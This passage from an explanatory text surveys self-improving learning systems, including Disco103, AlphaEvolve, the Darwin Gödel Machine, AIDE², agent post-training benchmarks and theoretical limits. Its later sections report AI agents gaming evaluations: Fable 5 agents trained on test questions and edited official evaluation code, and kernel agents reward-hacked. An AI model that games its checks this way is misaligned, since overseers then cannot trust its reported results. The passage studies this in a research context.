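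At first the meta-network's parameters are random, so agents that follow it learn nothing useful. A large population of agents, each in its own environment, trains with the shared meta-network. The program estimates the agents' performance and computes a *meta-gradient*, which gives a small change to the meta-network that would have improved it. The program applies the change, the agents continue training, and the process repeats. Finally, the researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents from scratch.

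The first version, Disco57, was trained on 57 Atari video games. Oh and colleagues tested it unchanged on two collections it had not seen, ProcGen, whose games keep generating new levels, and DMLab-30, whose tasks take place in three-dimensional mazes and rooms. They then added both collections to the training set, for a total of 103 environments, and produced Disco103. Neither version was trained on Crafter (a survival game), NetHack (a complex dungeon game) or Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes). Across these tests, Oh and colleagues report results that match or beat the best existing rules. The rule also worked for agents with more parameters, more data and different kinds of input and action than those used in its training.

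The rule improved as the number and variety of environments grew. Some of the same researchers had earlier used only toy environments, such as small grid worlds, to find a rule that could learn some Atari games reasonably well (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*). In the newer rule, Oh and colleagues found that the unassigned predictions had come to signal events a little way ahead, such as large rewards or moments when the agent would become less sure what to do.

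Few methods change the improver φ this directly. The outer loop produced the rule itself, while tuning only adjusts a few settings of a rule that people wrote. The comparison is also fair, because each rule trains new agents from scratch.

People still designed the space in which the search took place. They decided that a rule is a network with certain inputs and outputs, and that agents learn by gradient steps towards its targets. Choosing this space took skill, because it had to be wide enough to contain unfamiliar rules and smooth enough for a gradient to lead from a bad rule to a good one. The search cannot find a rule outside the space, such as one that lets an agent redesign its own network halfway through a game. The meta-gradient also moves by small improvements, so it is unlikely to reach a good rule if every rule on the way there is worse than the current one. The rewards came from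 the games, and a better rule for maximising reward does not solve the problem of specifying a good reward in tasks where nobody knows how to write one down. The procedure also provides no way for the finished rule to improve the search that produced it.

### How the rule does elsewhere

Because Oh and colleagues released Disco103, others could test it in conditions far from the original ones. Gaspard (2026) used it as a reference in *GREMLIN*, on six games with small agents that each got 4 million steps. The table shows the average score of five agents on each game, and higher is better. "Untrained" is a meta-network with random parameters, and GREMLIN is Gaspard's own learned rule.

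| Game | Untrained | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

DQN, first introduced more than a decade ago, beat Disco103 on four of the six. The last four are Atari games, and Disco103 had trained on Atari, but with large agents that saw images and had far longer lifetimes. Gaspard's agents read the 128 bytes of the console's memory. The results show that the rule's advantage depends on conditions unrelated to which game the agent plays, but they don't contradict the results of Oh and colleagues.

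The learning rule Disco103 has its own memory, which builds up over an agent's life. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) interfered with this memory while agents played Catch, a simple game with a falling ball and a paddle. With the memory intact, agents learned well when Luo multiplied all rewards by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, agents still coped with rewards from 1 to 1,000 times the normal size, but not with smaller ones. So the rule adjusts to the size of the rewards, which is a modest case of a learning rule adapting while it is in use. A memory copied from an agent with very different rewards did harm mainly if Luo kept restoring it. When Luo let it change, it partly recovered, and the score rose from 0.02 to 0.53, where 1 is perfect play.

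In another of Luo's experiments, the comparison between Disco103 and DQN depended on how much old experience each method stored for training. Disco103 seemed to recover much better when the controls of Catch suddenly switched sides, because DQN had a larger store and went on learning from games played with the old controls. With stores of equal size, DQN came out slightly ahead, and when Luo emptied the store at the switch, DQN was well ahead. The discovered rule was also not especially good at exploring. On DeepSea, a test in which an agent finds the reward only after a long run of correct moves, Disco103 solved about as many runs as DQN at a depth of 12, and neither was reliable beyond that.

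The learning rule Disco103 was itself learned from agents that play alone. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) used it to train agents whose partners were also learning, and found that it behaved differently from MAPPO, a rule designed for groups. To check whether poor settings explained the difference, the researchers tried nine combinations of learning rate and exploration for each rule. On fresh runs, the chosen settings raised Disco103's score by only 0.001 on one task and 0.016 on the other, too little to distinguish from chance, while MAPPO's score rose by 0.06 and 0.12. This suggests that Disco103's behaviour with changing partners comes from the rule itself rather than from its settings.

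Researchers don't yet know whether a neural network is the best form for such a rule. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that hardly anyone had compared the different ways of finding such rules.

### Only within the family?

The starting point that suited targets of 1 and 3 did badly on 10, and a step size that suited one slope failed on another. Kriuk argues more broadly that a meta-learner generalises within the family of tasks it trained on, but that its success outside that family is "no more guaranteed than out-of-distribution performance in ordinary learning". Meta-learning assumes that the training tasks are fixed, available beforehand and typical of later tasks, but real tasks change, sometimes into kinds nobody included. Kriuk adds that most meta-learning adapts parameters but leaves the design of the network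 and the optimiser unchanged. People also still have to choose the training tasks, just as they have to choose the outermost settings in Liu's argument about AutoML.

This is correct about what can be guaranteed, but when the family of tasks is very wide, the practical evidence is more encouraging than the small examples suggest. In 2022 Louis Kirsch and colleagues trained a transformer on tasks made from a single collection of handwritten digits. For each task, a program scrambled the images with a random transformation and shuffled the labels, so that the model could succeed only by learning from the examples it was given. As in the regression experiment, the model memorised the tasks when there were few of them and learned a more general procedure when there were very many. That procedure also worked, though imperfectly, on other image collections. How well the model could learn depended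 more on the size of its working memory than on its number of parameters.

One practical use of meta-learning is making predictions from tables of data, such as hospital records or house prices. TabPFN, from Noah Hollmann and colleagues, was trained on millions of artificial tables and no real ones. It reads a new table as context and predicts the missing column, without any training on that table. In 2025 they reported that, on tables of up to 10,000 rows, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest older methods did after four hours of tuning. It worked on real tables because the artificial ones were varied enough to cover them.

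Gaspard tried to do the same for learning rules, with random games in place of the 103 designed by people. In each game a random neural network determines what happens next. The agent sees 32 numbers that describe the current state, chooses one of four actions, and plays for 128 steps. A second random network prefers a certain action in each state, and a third, *f*, scores the state that follows. The reward is

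r = −½ × [1 if the action is not the preferred one, otherwise 0] + ½ × f(next state)

After training on sixteen such games, Gaspard's rule closed 88 to 98 per cent of the gap between random play and DQN on those games, depending on the group, and 96 per cent on four others not used in training. It also beat the untrained rule every time on the six human games, so training on meaningless games had improved its learning in games that people play.

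GREMLIN still scored below DQN on all six human games and below Disco103 on five. On Space Invaders, three of its agents came near DQN's average and two did worse than agents using the untrained rule. In Acrobot, an agent must swing a jointed arm back and forth to build up momentum before it can reach the goal. The random games reward almost every step and contain little that resembles this. Training also used very little computation. Gaspard's agents took 225 million steps, while those of Disco57 took about 34 billion to reach their best rule. With only one training run, we can't tell whether the family of random games was too narrow or the training too short.

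People also designed the random games. Gaspard chose the reward formula, rejected games in which one action was nearly always preferred, and kept only games on which a relative of DQN could beat simple fixed patterns of play. Kirsch chose the digits and the way to scramble them, and Hollmann and colleagues wrote the program that makes the tables. Each family of tasks has a hidden common structure, which the learner learned. Every learner depends on some regularity in its tasks (the no-free-lunch theorem is an exact version of this claim), and a person who learns chess also relies on habits formed elsewhere, so this dependence does not by itself count against machines. But in the systems described here, people picked the regularities, and the learner had no way to detect when they stopped holding.

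Since his 1987 diploma thesis, Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked towards systems in which no level of learning stays fixed. This work includes the Gödel machine, a later design for a program that rewrites itself once it can prove the change is worthwhile, and research with Kirsch on learning algorithms that are general because they are small. In a 2020 design, he and Kirsch replaced each weight in a larger network with a copy of one tiny network. The copies share their parameters, which leaves little room to store facts about particular tasks, so the outer loop has to find a rule for learning. The rules it found differed from gradient descent and could learn from datasets outside the training family.

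In 2022 Kirsch and Schmidhuber tried to do without the outer loop. Their network changes its own parameters, including those that govern how it makes the changes, and a simple scheme gives more computing time to the versions that score better. The network learned to solve bandit problems (choosing between slot machines with unknown odds) and basic control tasks, and it became better at modifying itself along the way. These problems are far simpler than those Disco103 can handle. Kirsch and Schmidhuber had removed the designed meta-learning algorithm, but they still supplied the network's structure, the score and the rule for allocating computing time.

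## AI agents that rewrite code and run training for other systems

A coding agent can replace a whole block of a program at once, whereas a meta-gradient moves in small steps. The agent can then run the new program to see whether the change helped. Karpathy's agent did this with 630 lines of training code. Larger systems now do the same with the code that runs on Google's chips, other agents, and the post-training of large language models.

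The loop is much the same in all of them. For the bird classifier it could go like this:

1. A program picks one version of the training code from those it has tried so far.
2. A language model reads the code, its score and some notes on earlier failures, and proposes an edit, such as adding artificial rain to the clips.
3. The program applies the edit and trains a classifier.
4. An evaluator scores the classifier on the validation clips.
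5. The program keeps or discards the new version and returns to the first step.

People write the starting code, the evaluator and the rule for which versions of the code to keep. The simplest rule is to keep only the best version so far. But a larger network might score worse until a later edit lowers its learning rate, so some systems also keep weaker versions and build on them.

### AlphaEvolve and the cost of training Gemini

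*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a system of this kind at Google DeepMind. The user supplies a working program, marks the blocks that the system may change, and writes a function that runs the program and returns one or more scores. Two versions of Gemini write the edits: a fast model that produces many, and a stronger one that occasionally produces better ones. The evaluator runs quick tests first to eliminate bad candidates early, and can use around 100 hours of computing to test a promising one. The language models also write some of their own instructions, which evolve in a separate database, so a small part of the system making the improvements changes too.

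Training Gemini involves multiplying very large matrices, which small programs called *kernels* do piece by piece. AlphaEvolve found a better way to cut the matrices into pieces. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the company's announcement of the system, this made the kernel 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. The second number is so much smaller because the kernel accounts for only part of the training:

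time saved = share of training time × (1 − 1/speed-up)

The kernel became 1.23 times as fast and training time fell by 1 per cent, so the kernel had taken about 5 per cent of training time. Eliminating it entirely would therefore have saved only about 5 per cent. The announcement also reports a speed-up of up to 32.5 per cent for FlashAttention, a widely used kernel in transformers, where the total saving likewise depends on the kernel's share of the running time. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), of Google Cloud, add that a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity.

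This method suits kernels well because a program can check that a new kernel gives the same results as the old one and runs faster. Novikov and colleagues exclude problems that need manual experiments, because the system can't score those by itself.

AlphaEvolve thus helped to train the model it runs on. Using 1 per cent less computing to train Gemini does not make it better at programming, but people could use the saved computing to train a stronger Gemini. That would help AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues found works better with stronger language models.

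Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report from a year later, describes larger gains. The system took two days to find rules for managing a cache (a store of recently used data), work that had previously taken people months. Klarna, a payments company, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers while also improving the model. Google DeepMind chose these successes, and the report doesn't include how often AlphaEvolve found nothing or what engineers could have done with the same computing power.

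### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The code around a language model, called the *harness*, determines which tools the model has, what it reads and how often it may try again. An agent can edit this code like any other program. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built an agent that edits its own harness. The name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which requires a proof that a change is worthwhile, but this agent uses tests instead.

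The system starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. In each iteration it picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, and those with high scores and few descendants are more likely to be picked. The parent reads the logs of its own coding tasks, proposes one new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The new agent then tries ten coding tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent. The agent that scored highest on one benchmark had two ancestors that scored worse than their own parents.

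Over 80 iterations, which took about two weeks, the score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real Python software, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the 50 tasks used in the search, but the same agent scored only 30.7 per cent on the complete benchmark. The starting agent scored about 14 per cent on both sets, so the 50 tasks were not noticeably easier. The 7-point difference is probably due to luck, because the agent was chosen as the best of many on so few tasks.

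Most of the improvement was real, however. The agent had learned to view and replace a few lines instead of whole files, and to make several attempts and choose between them. These changes also helped with other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search had not used, the original harness scored 19.0 per cent on SWE-bench and the new one scored 59.5 per cent. The gains transferred less evenly between benchmarks. The harness from the SWE-bench search raised the Polyglot score from 14.2 to 28.9 per cent, but the harness from the Polyglot search raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0 to 24.5 per cent.

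The agents could not change the language model's parameters, the benchmarks, the archive or the way the system picked parents.

### AIDE² and its hidden scores

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, used one agent to rewrite another. Their system, AIDE², comes from the company Weco AI. In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code, a score to raise and a fixed budget in dollars. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's harness. The grade of a research agent *a* is its average over T tasks:

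g(a) = (1/T) Σ hidden score of a's solution to task t

The research agent sees only a public score while it works on a task. The grade comes from separate data that the agent never sees, and the outer loop keeps a rewrite only if its grade beats the best so far. The budget is fixed, so a rewrite can't get a better grade by using more resources.

The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites in eight days, and the loop kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by a commercial agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Two further runs kept two and four rewrites.

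The original research agent, AIDE₀, always built on its best solution and put the whole history of its attempts into every prompt. The final version, AIDE₈₅, divides its effort among five styles of solution, from cautious to radical, and every fifth step it tries a different style on the best solution so far. It also reads a short summary instead of the full history, which made prompts 7 to 50 times shorter on the outside benchmarks and so allowed more attempts for the same money. Some of the new code has no effect. For example, one rule was meant to discount lucky scores, but it never changed which solution the agent picked when the researchers replayed it on past runs.

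On four benchmarks not used in the search, AIDE₈₅ matched or beat the commercial agent. On code for weather forecasting, a subject absent from the search, AIDE₈₅ and AIDE₄₇ (the best agent from the first half of the run) found nearly the same improvement in all three attempts, while AIDE₀ and the commercial agent found a comparable improvement in at most one. But AIDE₄₇ beat AIDE₈₅ on two of the four benchmarks, so the later rewrites did not help everywhere.

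Srikanth and colleagues call the loop recursive because each surviving rewrite becomes the code that the next round edits. But the same outer agent, the commercial agent running on Claude Opus 4.7, made all 99 proposals. In the two equations for learner and improver, AIDE₀ to AIDE₈₅ are versions of the learner *x*, and the improver φ did not change.

### Post-training a model with 30 billion parameters

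Neither of these systems changed the parameters of a language model. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues at Amazon (2026) had agents post-train Nemotron, a 30-billion-parameter open model from NVIDIA, for a public logic-puzzle competition. A training run at this size takes too long for hundreds of trials, so the agents had only four rounds.

In each round, eight copies of the same agent start from a training setup that people built and checked. One reruns the setup unchanged to show how much scores vary by chance, and the other seven each try a different kind of change. Another agent then summarises the results, and a *meta agent* rewrites the instructions for the next round. An earlier version had specialists for data, training and evaluation who passed work to one another, like a human team. It failed, and Shi and colleagues blame the unexplained variation that built up as each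 agent continued from another's unfinished work.

| Round | Internal score | Public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Setup written by people | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

On 1 June 2026 the model ranked eighth of about 4,000 entries, and the best entry scored 0.87. In the third round the agents had found ways to raise the internal score, mainly through better results on equation puzzles, but the leaderboard score hardly changed. When one agent reduced the share of equation puzzles in training, the internal score on them fell but the leaderboard score did not. The meta agent then told the agents in the next round to look for changes that raised the leaderboard score, even if they lowered the internal score.

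The system noticed a gap between the two scores and acted sensibly on it, which is useful. But the meta agent worked under fixed rules in which people had already specified that the leaderboard score was decisive and that such a gap was a warning sign. Shi and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they see this as discovery rather than optimisation because the system changed what counted as evidence.

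The leaderboard also guided the search after every round, so 0.86 is not an independent test result. Human competitors could use the leaderboard the same way, so the comparison with them is still informative. The campaign ran only once.

*EvoTrainer* (2026) goes further by letting agents revise the tools that diagnose a training run, and reports beating a human-designed training recipe by 4.39 points. But its agents had less freedom in another respect, because people still confirmed each training launch and each new version, as *AutoRL* (2026) points out.

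### Good execution and a fixed strategy

An agent that post-trains a model must first choose a method. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to reproduce example answers. This training can change all of the model's parameters or, in *parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, only a small add-on, which takes less computing power. The agent can also choose reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for right answers. PostTrainBench, a benchmark that Ben Rank and colleagues published in 2026, gives an agent a small base model, a test on which to raise the model's score, one graphics processor and ten hours.

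Agents are often good at repairs. In one run that *EvoMaster* (2026) describes, the first model an agent trained scored zero on a set of science questions. The agent looked into the failure, changed the format of the training data and tried again. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, call this kind of work *execution*. It also includes tuning hyperparameters and fixing bugs. *Strategy* is the choice of training method, source of data and order of training stages. They split the distance between a run's score V and the best possible score V* accordingly:

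V* − V = [V* − V*(s₁)] + [V*(s₁) − V]

V*(s₁) is the best score that the run's initial strategy s₁ could reach. If an agent chose supervised fine-tuning and scored 60, when that strategy could reach 65 and the best strategy could reach 80, then it lost 5 points to execution and 15 to strategy. Tuning the chosen strategy further would not recover the 15. Nobody knows the two maxima in practice, so the equation clarifies the distinction but can't be used to measure either loss.

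Lim and colleagues examined 1,338 PostTrainBench runs covering seven tests, four base models of up to 4 billion parameters, and three coding tools. On average, the agents improved on the base model in every test. Lim and colleagues call the agents reliable, but this is an overstatement because no training started in 438 of the runs.

The first choice of strategy depended mostly on the tool. Where the strategy could be identified, Claude Code began by fine-tuning all parameters in 72 per cent of runs, while OpenAI's Codex CLI began with the method that needs less compute in 90 per cent. This difference appeared with every combination of test and base model. After that the agents rarely changed strategy, doing so in only 74 (2.1 per cent) of 3,557 steps from one training run to the next. Even on AIME 2025, where scores stayed close to zero, Claude Code changed strategy in only 10.6 per cent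 of steps.

The 2.1 per cent is probably a little low, because the researchers often could not tell where the training data came from. Of the 1,401 steps where they could, 38 (2.7 per cent) changed the source. If the other steps were similar, the total would be nearer 4 per cent.

Lim and colleagues had Claude Code, running on Opus 4.6, train a base model with 1.7 billion parameters. They gave Claude Code a journal of its experiments, a library of advice on training, and a second agent that evaluated its models. The tests were school mathematics (GSM8K), short programming tasks (HumanEval) and AIME 2025. The average score rose from 33.3 to 48.6 per cent. The researchers also examined one run per test, and in those runs Claude Code followed all 22 of the evaluator's suggestions about execution but none of the 21 about strategy.

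The count of 21 includes repeats, because a suggestion was counted each time the evaluator made it. On HumanEval, the evaluator recommended reinforcement learning in 11 of its 14 reports. The agent wrote the code for it but never ran it, and instead trained 14 variants of supervised fine-tuning. The average score on HumanEval still almost doubled, from 32.0 to 62.8 per cent. This is hard to reconcile with Lim and colleagues' claim that execution had little room left to improve.

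More thinking did not lead the agent to a new strategy either. On GSM8K, about 90 per cent of the improvement came in the first half of the tokens it used. The strategy did change when a person reviewed the plan before training. On AIME 2025, the reviewer asked for reinforcement learning. The agent carried it out competently but stuck with it just as firmly after the scores collapsed.

In the last experiment, the researchers restarted one finished run per test from the middle with a new instruction. One instruction was to switch to reinforcement learning, and another was only to reconsider the strategy. Each restarted run had the time left in the original run. The last row of the table gives the average of three other runs with the same journal, library and evaluator and no human help.

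| Run | GSM8K | HumanEval | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 47.8% | 52.0% | 0 of 30 |
| Told to reconsider | 48.0% | 31.7% | 1 of 30 |
| Told to switch | 65.2% | 62.8% | 2 of 30 |
| Three other runs, average | 77.3% | 62.8% | 1.7 of 30 |

Telling the agent to switch away from supervised fine-tuning raised its GSM8K score by 17.44 points. When it was only reminded and left to decide, it kept supervised fine-tuning on all three tests. But the GSM8K run was unusually poor, and even after the switch it ended 12 points below the average of runs without human help. On the other two tests, the switch brought the result only to about average. These gains are weaker evidence than they seem that human advice would improve a typical run, because the one-sentence instruction came from a person who knew the whole run in advance.

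Changing strategy more often would not always help, either. Of the 35 changes of training method that Lim and colleagues examined in the large collection, 15 were returns to supervised fine-tuning. One switch to another method raised the score from 8 to 16.7 per cent, while another lowered it from 0.539 to 0.478. Some caution is reasonable when an agent has only ten hours in total, because it may finish with nothing if it abandons a working method late. The trade-off would be different for an agent with several weeks and a larger model.

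The follow-up experiments also used an older agent, Opus 4.6. Lim and colleagues tried Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5, but excluded these agents because their results varied too much or because they trained on the test questions. Without the extra help, Fable 5 reached 54.3 per cent on HumanEval in one run, compared with an average of 32.0 per cent for Opus 4.6. Nobody has yet measured whether the newer agents change strategy more readily.

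### Higher scores without better systems

An agent that retrains the bird classifier could raise its score without helping it identify more birds, either by adding the validation clips to the training data or by editing the scoring program to ignore quiet clips. In some of the Fable 5 runs, the agent did both, training on test data and modifying the official evaluation code. In one AIME run, the agent's own evaluation gave a score of 13.3 per cent, while the official evaluation gave zero.

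An agent can also exploit a score without breaking any rule. Srikanth and colleagues had their agents speed up kernels, with a reward for how fast each kernel ran on its own. They then used the kernels in training real models and checked how much of the speedup remained. When the two results diverged, they counted the case as *reward hacking*, meaning a better score without the intended improvement. This happened in 55 per cent of cases with AIDE₀, 39 per cent with AIDE₄₇ and 32 per cent with AIDE₈₅. The decline is encouraging because the search had never measured reward hacking. The commercial agent also had 39 per cent, but with only 38 cases, the difference between it and AIDE₈₅ is three cases.

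Hidden tests make most of these tricks useless. If the bird clips used to decide whether to keep a change are on a computer the agent can't reach, it can't train on them or edit their scoring. A change that only fits the visible clips is then rejected. AIDE² used hidden tests for every rewrite, which may be one reason its agents became less likely to exploit the public score, although the experiment did not test that explanation.

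Hidden scores become less reliable with repeated use, however. The outer agent in AIDE² read 99 rounds of grades, and a grade that is high by luck remains the standard that later rewrites have to beat. The four outside benchmarks never influenced the search, so they served the same purpose as the bird classifier's test clips.

A hidden evaluator can also be wrong. One scoring script in AIDE² gave a solution no credit if a single test case crashed, and AIDE₈₅ includes a patch that prevents this. The repair was sensible, but it could also raise the agent's score without improving its research.

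### Whether an improved agent is a better improver

Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that is better at coding is also better at improving itself, because editing its harness is a coding task. They tested this by running a second search in which the original, unimproved agent wrote all the changes. Performance in that search rose at first but soon levelled off, while it kept rising in the search where agents edited themselves. This is evidence that the later agents wrote better changes than the original one. But the original was deliberately primitive, with two basic tools, so it was easy to surpass. The result also doesn't show that each generation was better at making improvements than the one before.

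In a harder test, Srikanth and colleagues gave AIDE₄₇ the job of the outer agent and compared it with the commercial agent that had done that job in the original search. Each had three runs of 50 steps to improve the same research agent, AIDE₄₇ itself. The average final grades were 0.780 for AIDE₄₇ and 0.782 for the commercial agent. AIDE₄₇ got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the commercial agent, but the individual runs varied so much that they call the result inconclusive. The test did not include AIDE₀, so it can't show whether AIDE₄₇ had become better than its ancestor at improving agents.

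Other systems try to select for this ability directly. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by how well its whole line of descendants does instead of by its own score. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) lists Gödel Agent and the hyperagents among the systems that can also edit their own self-modification procedure, which the Darwin Gödel Machine could not fully do. Testing whether such edits help is slow and expensive. A single 100-step run of AIDE² took eight days, and Srikanth and colleagues judged that the extra runs needed to settle their own comparison would cost too much.

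## What mathematics says about the limits of self-improving learners

Several writers claim to have proved limits on what any learner can do, no matter how it modifies itself. Each proof depends on assumptions, and most of the disagreement is about whether real systems satisfy them.

### No free lunch

Suppose clips of birdsong differ only in whether the pitch rises or falls and whether the notes repeat. That makes four kinds of clip. Each kind is either a wren or some other bird, so there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to label them. A learner sees the correct labels for the two rising kinds and has to predict the labels for the two falling kinds. Four of the 16 labellings fit what it has seen. The table shows how many of the two predictions two different learners get right under each of these four labellings.

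| Falling, repeated notes | Falling, no repeats | Learner that predicts wren, wren | Learner that predicts wren, other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wren | Wren | 2 | 1 |
| Wren | Other | 1 | 2 |
| Other | Wren | 1 | 0 |
| Other | Other | 0 | 1 |

If all the labellings are equally likely, both learners average one right prediction out of two, and so does any other learner. This is a small case of the *no-free-lunch theorem*: no learner does better than chance on examples it hasn't seen when its results are averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. Self-improvement doesn't help, because however often a learner rewrites itself, it still ends up making some pair of predictions, and every pair has the same average.

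The result depends entirely on the equal weights, which mean that the known labels give no evidence about the others. If the species instead depends on just one of the two features, only four of the 16 labellings are possible. If both rising kinds are also known to be wrens, only one of those four remains, and a learner that assumes a single feature matters will get both falling kinds right every time.

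In a 2017 essay, François Chollet used the theorem to argue that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence", since no method can beat chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. He pointed out that someone who considers every sequence of coin flips equally likely must still give heads a probability of one half after a thousand heads in a row. Nobody reasons like this, because the real world is full of patterns that continue.

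An old formula, Laplace's rule of succession, makes use of one kind of pattern. After M heads and N tails,

probability of heads next = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, this gives 5/6. The rule adapts to a coin with any bias, and if the coin is fair it does only slightly worse than guessing 50-50. But it ignores the order of the flips. After HTTHTTHTTHTT it gives heads a probability of 36 per cent, whereas a person would be almost certain of heads. So a person is a more general predictor than Laplace's rule, which is more general than a rule that always gives heads 73 per cent. The most general predictor is *Solomonoff induction*, which considers every computable pattern and gives more weight to simpler ones, much as Legg and Hutter's score does with environments, but no real computer can run it.

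This answers Chollet's use of the theorem, though he had other arguments that don't depend on it. General intelligence only has to work across the wide range of problems that arise in a world with regularities, and the theorem is about an average over worlds that mostly have none. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist whom MIRI quotes, said that citing the theorem to show limits of AI is "not a promising sign". But the reply doesn't show that a machine can become as general as a person. Laplace's rule will never learn the HTT pattern, even after a million flips, because it can't represent order. To learn patterns outside the set it can represent, a learner has to enlarge that set.

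### When a learner enlarges what it can represent

*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies a danger of enlarging that set. The paper models a learner that can change five parts of itself: its learning rule, the family of predictors it can represent, its architecture, the machine it runs on, and the procedure that proposes and approves changes. The learner makes a change whenever it can prove, from the limited evidence it has, that the change immediately raises its *utility*. Utility is a score, such as accuracy on the validation clips, so it can rise even if the learner does no better on new clips.

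The *VC dimension* of a family of predictors measures its capacity. It is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. For example, classifiers that answer "wren" when a clip's average pitch is above some threshold have a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold can label a lower clip "wren" and a higher one "other". If the classifiers can instead use the sign of any polynomial in the pitch, up to degree d, the VC dimension is d + 1.

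Capacity matters because we learn nothing from a good fit if the family can fit anything. Polynomials of degree 9 can fit all 1,024 possible labellings of ten clips with different pitches, including random ones, so a perfect fit is no evidence about the next clip. Polynomials of degree 1 can fit only 20 of them, so a perfect fit is unlikely to be luck.

Wang and colleagues collect every predictor that the learner could reach through any series of changes its policy allows, and call the whole collection G. Their main theorem is

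learning stays possible if and only if VC(G) ≤ K for some finite K

"Possible" here means that, for any margin and level of confidence, some fixed number of examples is enough to bring the learner within that margin of the best predictor in G with that confidence. The same number must work for every source of data. It grows roughly in proportion to K, and if the capacity of G has no limit, no number is enough for every source. Adding layers to a network can enlarge G, but changing the learning rate does not.

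A learner could cross this boundary through steps that each look sensible. Suppose it raises the degree of its polynomial by one whenever that increases its utility. A higher degree never fits the existing clips worse, so the learner finds no reason in them to stop. Wang and colleagues prove that this growth continues forever if the learner can always find a change that adds capacity without harming the fit, and if its utility includes a bonus for capacity itself. Including the bonus assumes much of the conclusion. Without it, a learner whose policy sets no limit on capacity can still lose the guarantee, but the proof doesn't show that a sensible utility would lead it to add that much capacity.

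A system can also lose the guarantee and still learn. A computer with B bits of memory can store at most 2^B different predictors, which limits their VC dimension to B, so every real computer meets the theorem's condition. But the bird classifier's 200,000 parameters take up 6.4 million bits at 32 bits each. A guarantee based on that figure would require millions of clips, and the volunteers have only 4,000 for training. Their classifier may still work well, because birdsong has regularities that this kind of training tends to find. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern networks often do far better than worst-case theory predicts.

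They propose a rule for staying on the safe side, which they call Two-Gate. The learner may accept a change only if the new family stays inside a larger family, fixed in advance, of capacity at most K, and if the error on the validation data falls by at least 2ε + τ. Here τ is the improvement the rule should guarantee, and ε allows for luck:

ε ≈ √( (K + ln(1/δ)) / n )

where n is the number of validation examples and δ is the accepted risk that the allowance is too small. Every accepted change then lowers the true error by at least τ. This protection is expensive. With K = 20, 500 validation clips and a risk of 5 per cent, ε is about 0.21 (ignoring a constant factor), so a change would have to cut the error by more than 43 percentage points. Even with 50,000 clips it would have to cut it by more than 4. Few changes to a real system help that much, so the rule would reject most of the good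 ones.

The rule also means that a learner with a fixed amount of data must eventually stop improving. If the classifier starts with an error of 30 per cent, the best predictor in the capped family has an error of 10 per cent, and τ is 2 percentage points, the learner can accept at most ten changes. After that, it needs a higher cap and therefore more data.

The rule works only if the learner can't weaken it. An agent that can edit the rule may find that a looser version raises its utility, much as some Fable 5 agents changed the official evaluation code to get better scores. Wang and colleagues suggest that every change to the rule should also preserve the cap, but they don't claim to have solved this regress. Their theorems also assume independent examples from one unchanging source. An agent that chooses its own data breaks this assumption. So does a model that trains on its own output,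 which also risks model collapse.

### The Gödel machine

The learners in this model accept any change that raises their utility now, even if it does harm later. The Gödel machine has a much stricter test. As Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes it, the machine starts with an ordinary program for solving problems and a second program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own initial code, whatever is known about its environment, and its utility *u*, for example the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher looks for a replacement program together with a proof that

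u(switch to the replacement now) > u(keep the current program)

If it finds one, the machine runs the replacement, which may rewrite any of the software, including the searcher.

The right-hand side covers everything the current program might do later, including finding an even better replacement. If waiting were worth more, the inequality would be false and could not be proved from correct axioms. Schmidhuber therefore calls each change globally optimal, given the utility and the axioms. The same reasoning applies to changes in the improver φ. The machine adopts a new proof searcher only if it can prove that switching is worth more than waiting, counting the effects on all later rewrites, so it needs no higher level to judge its improvements.

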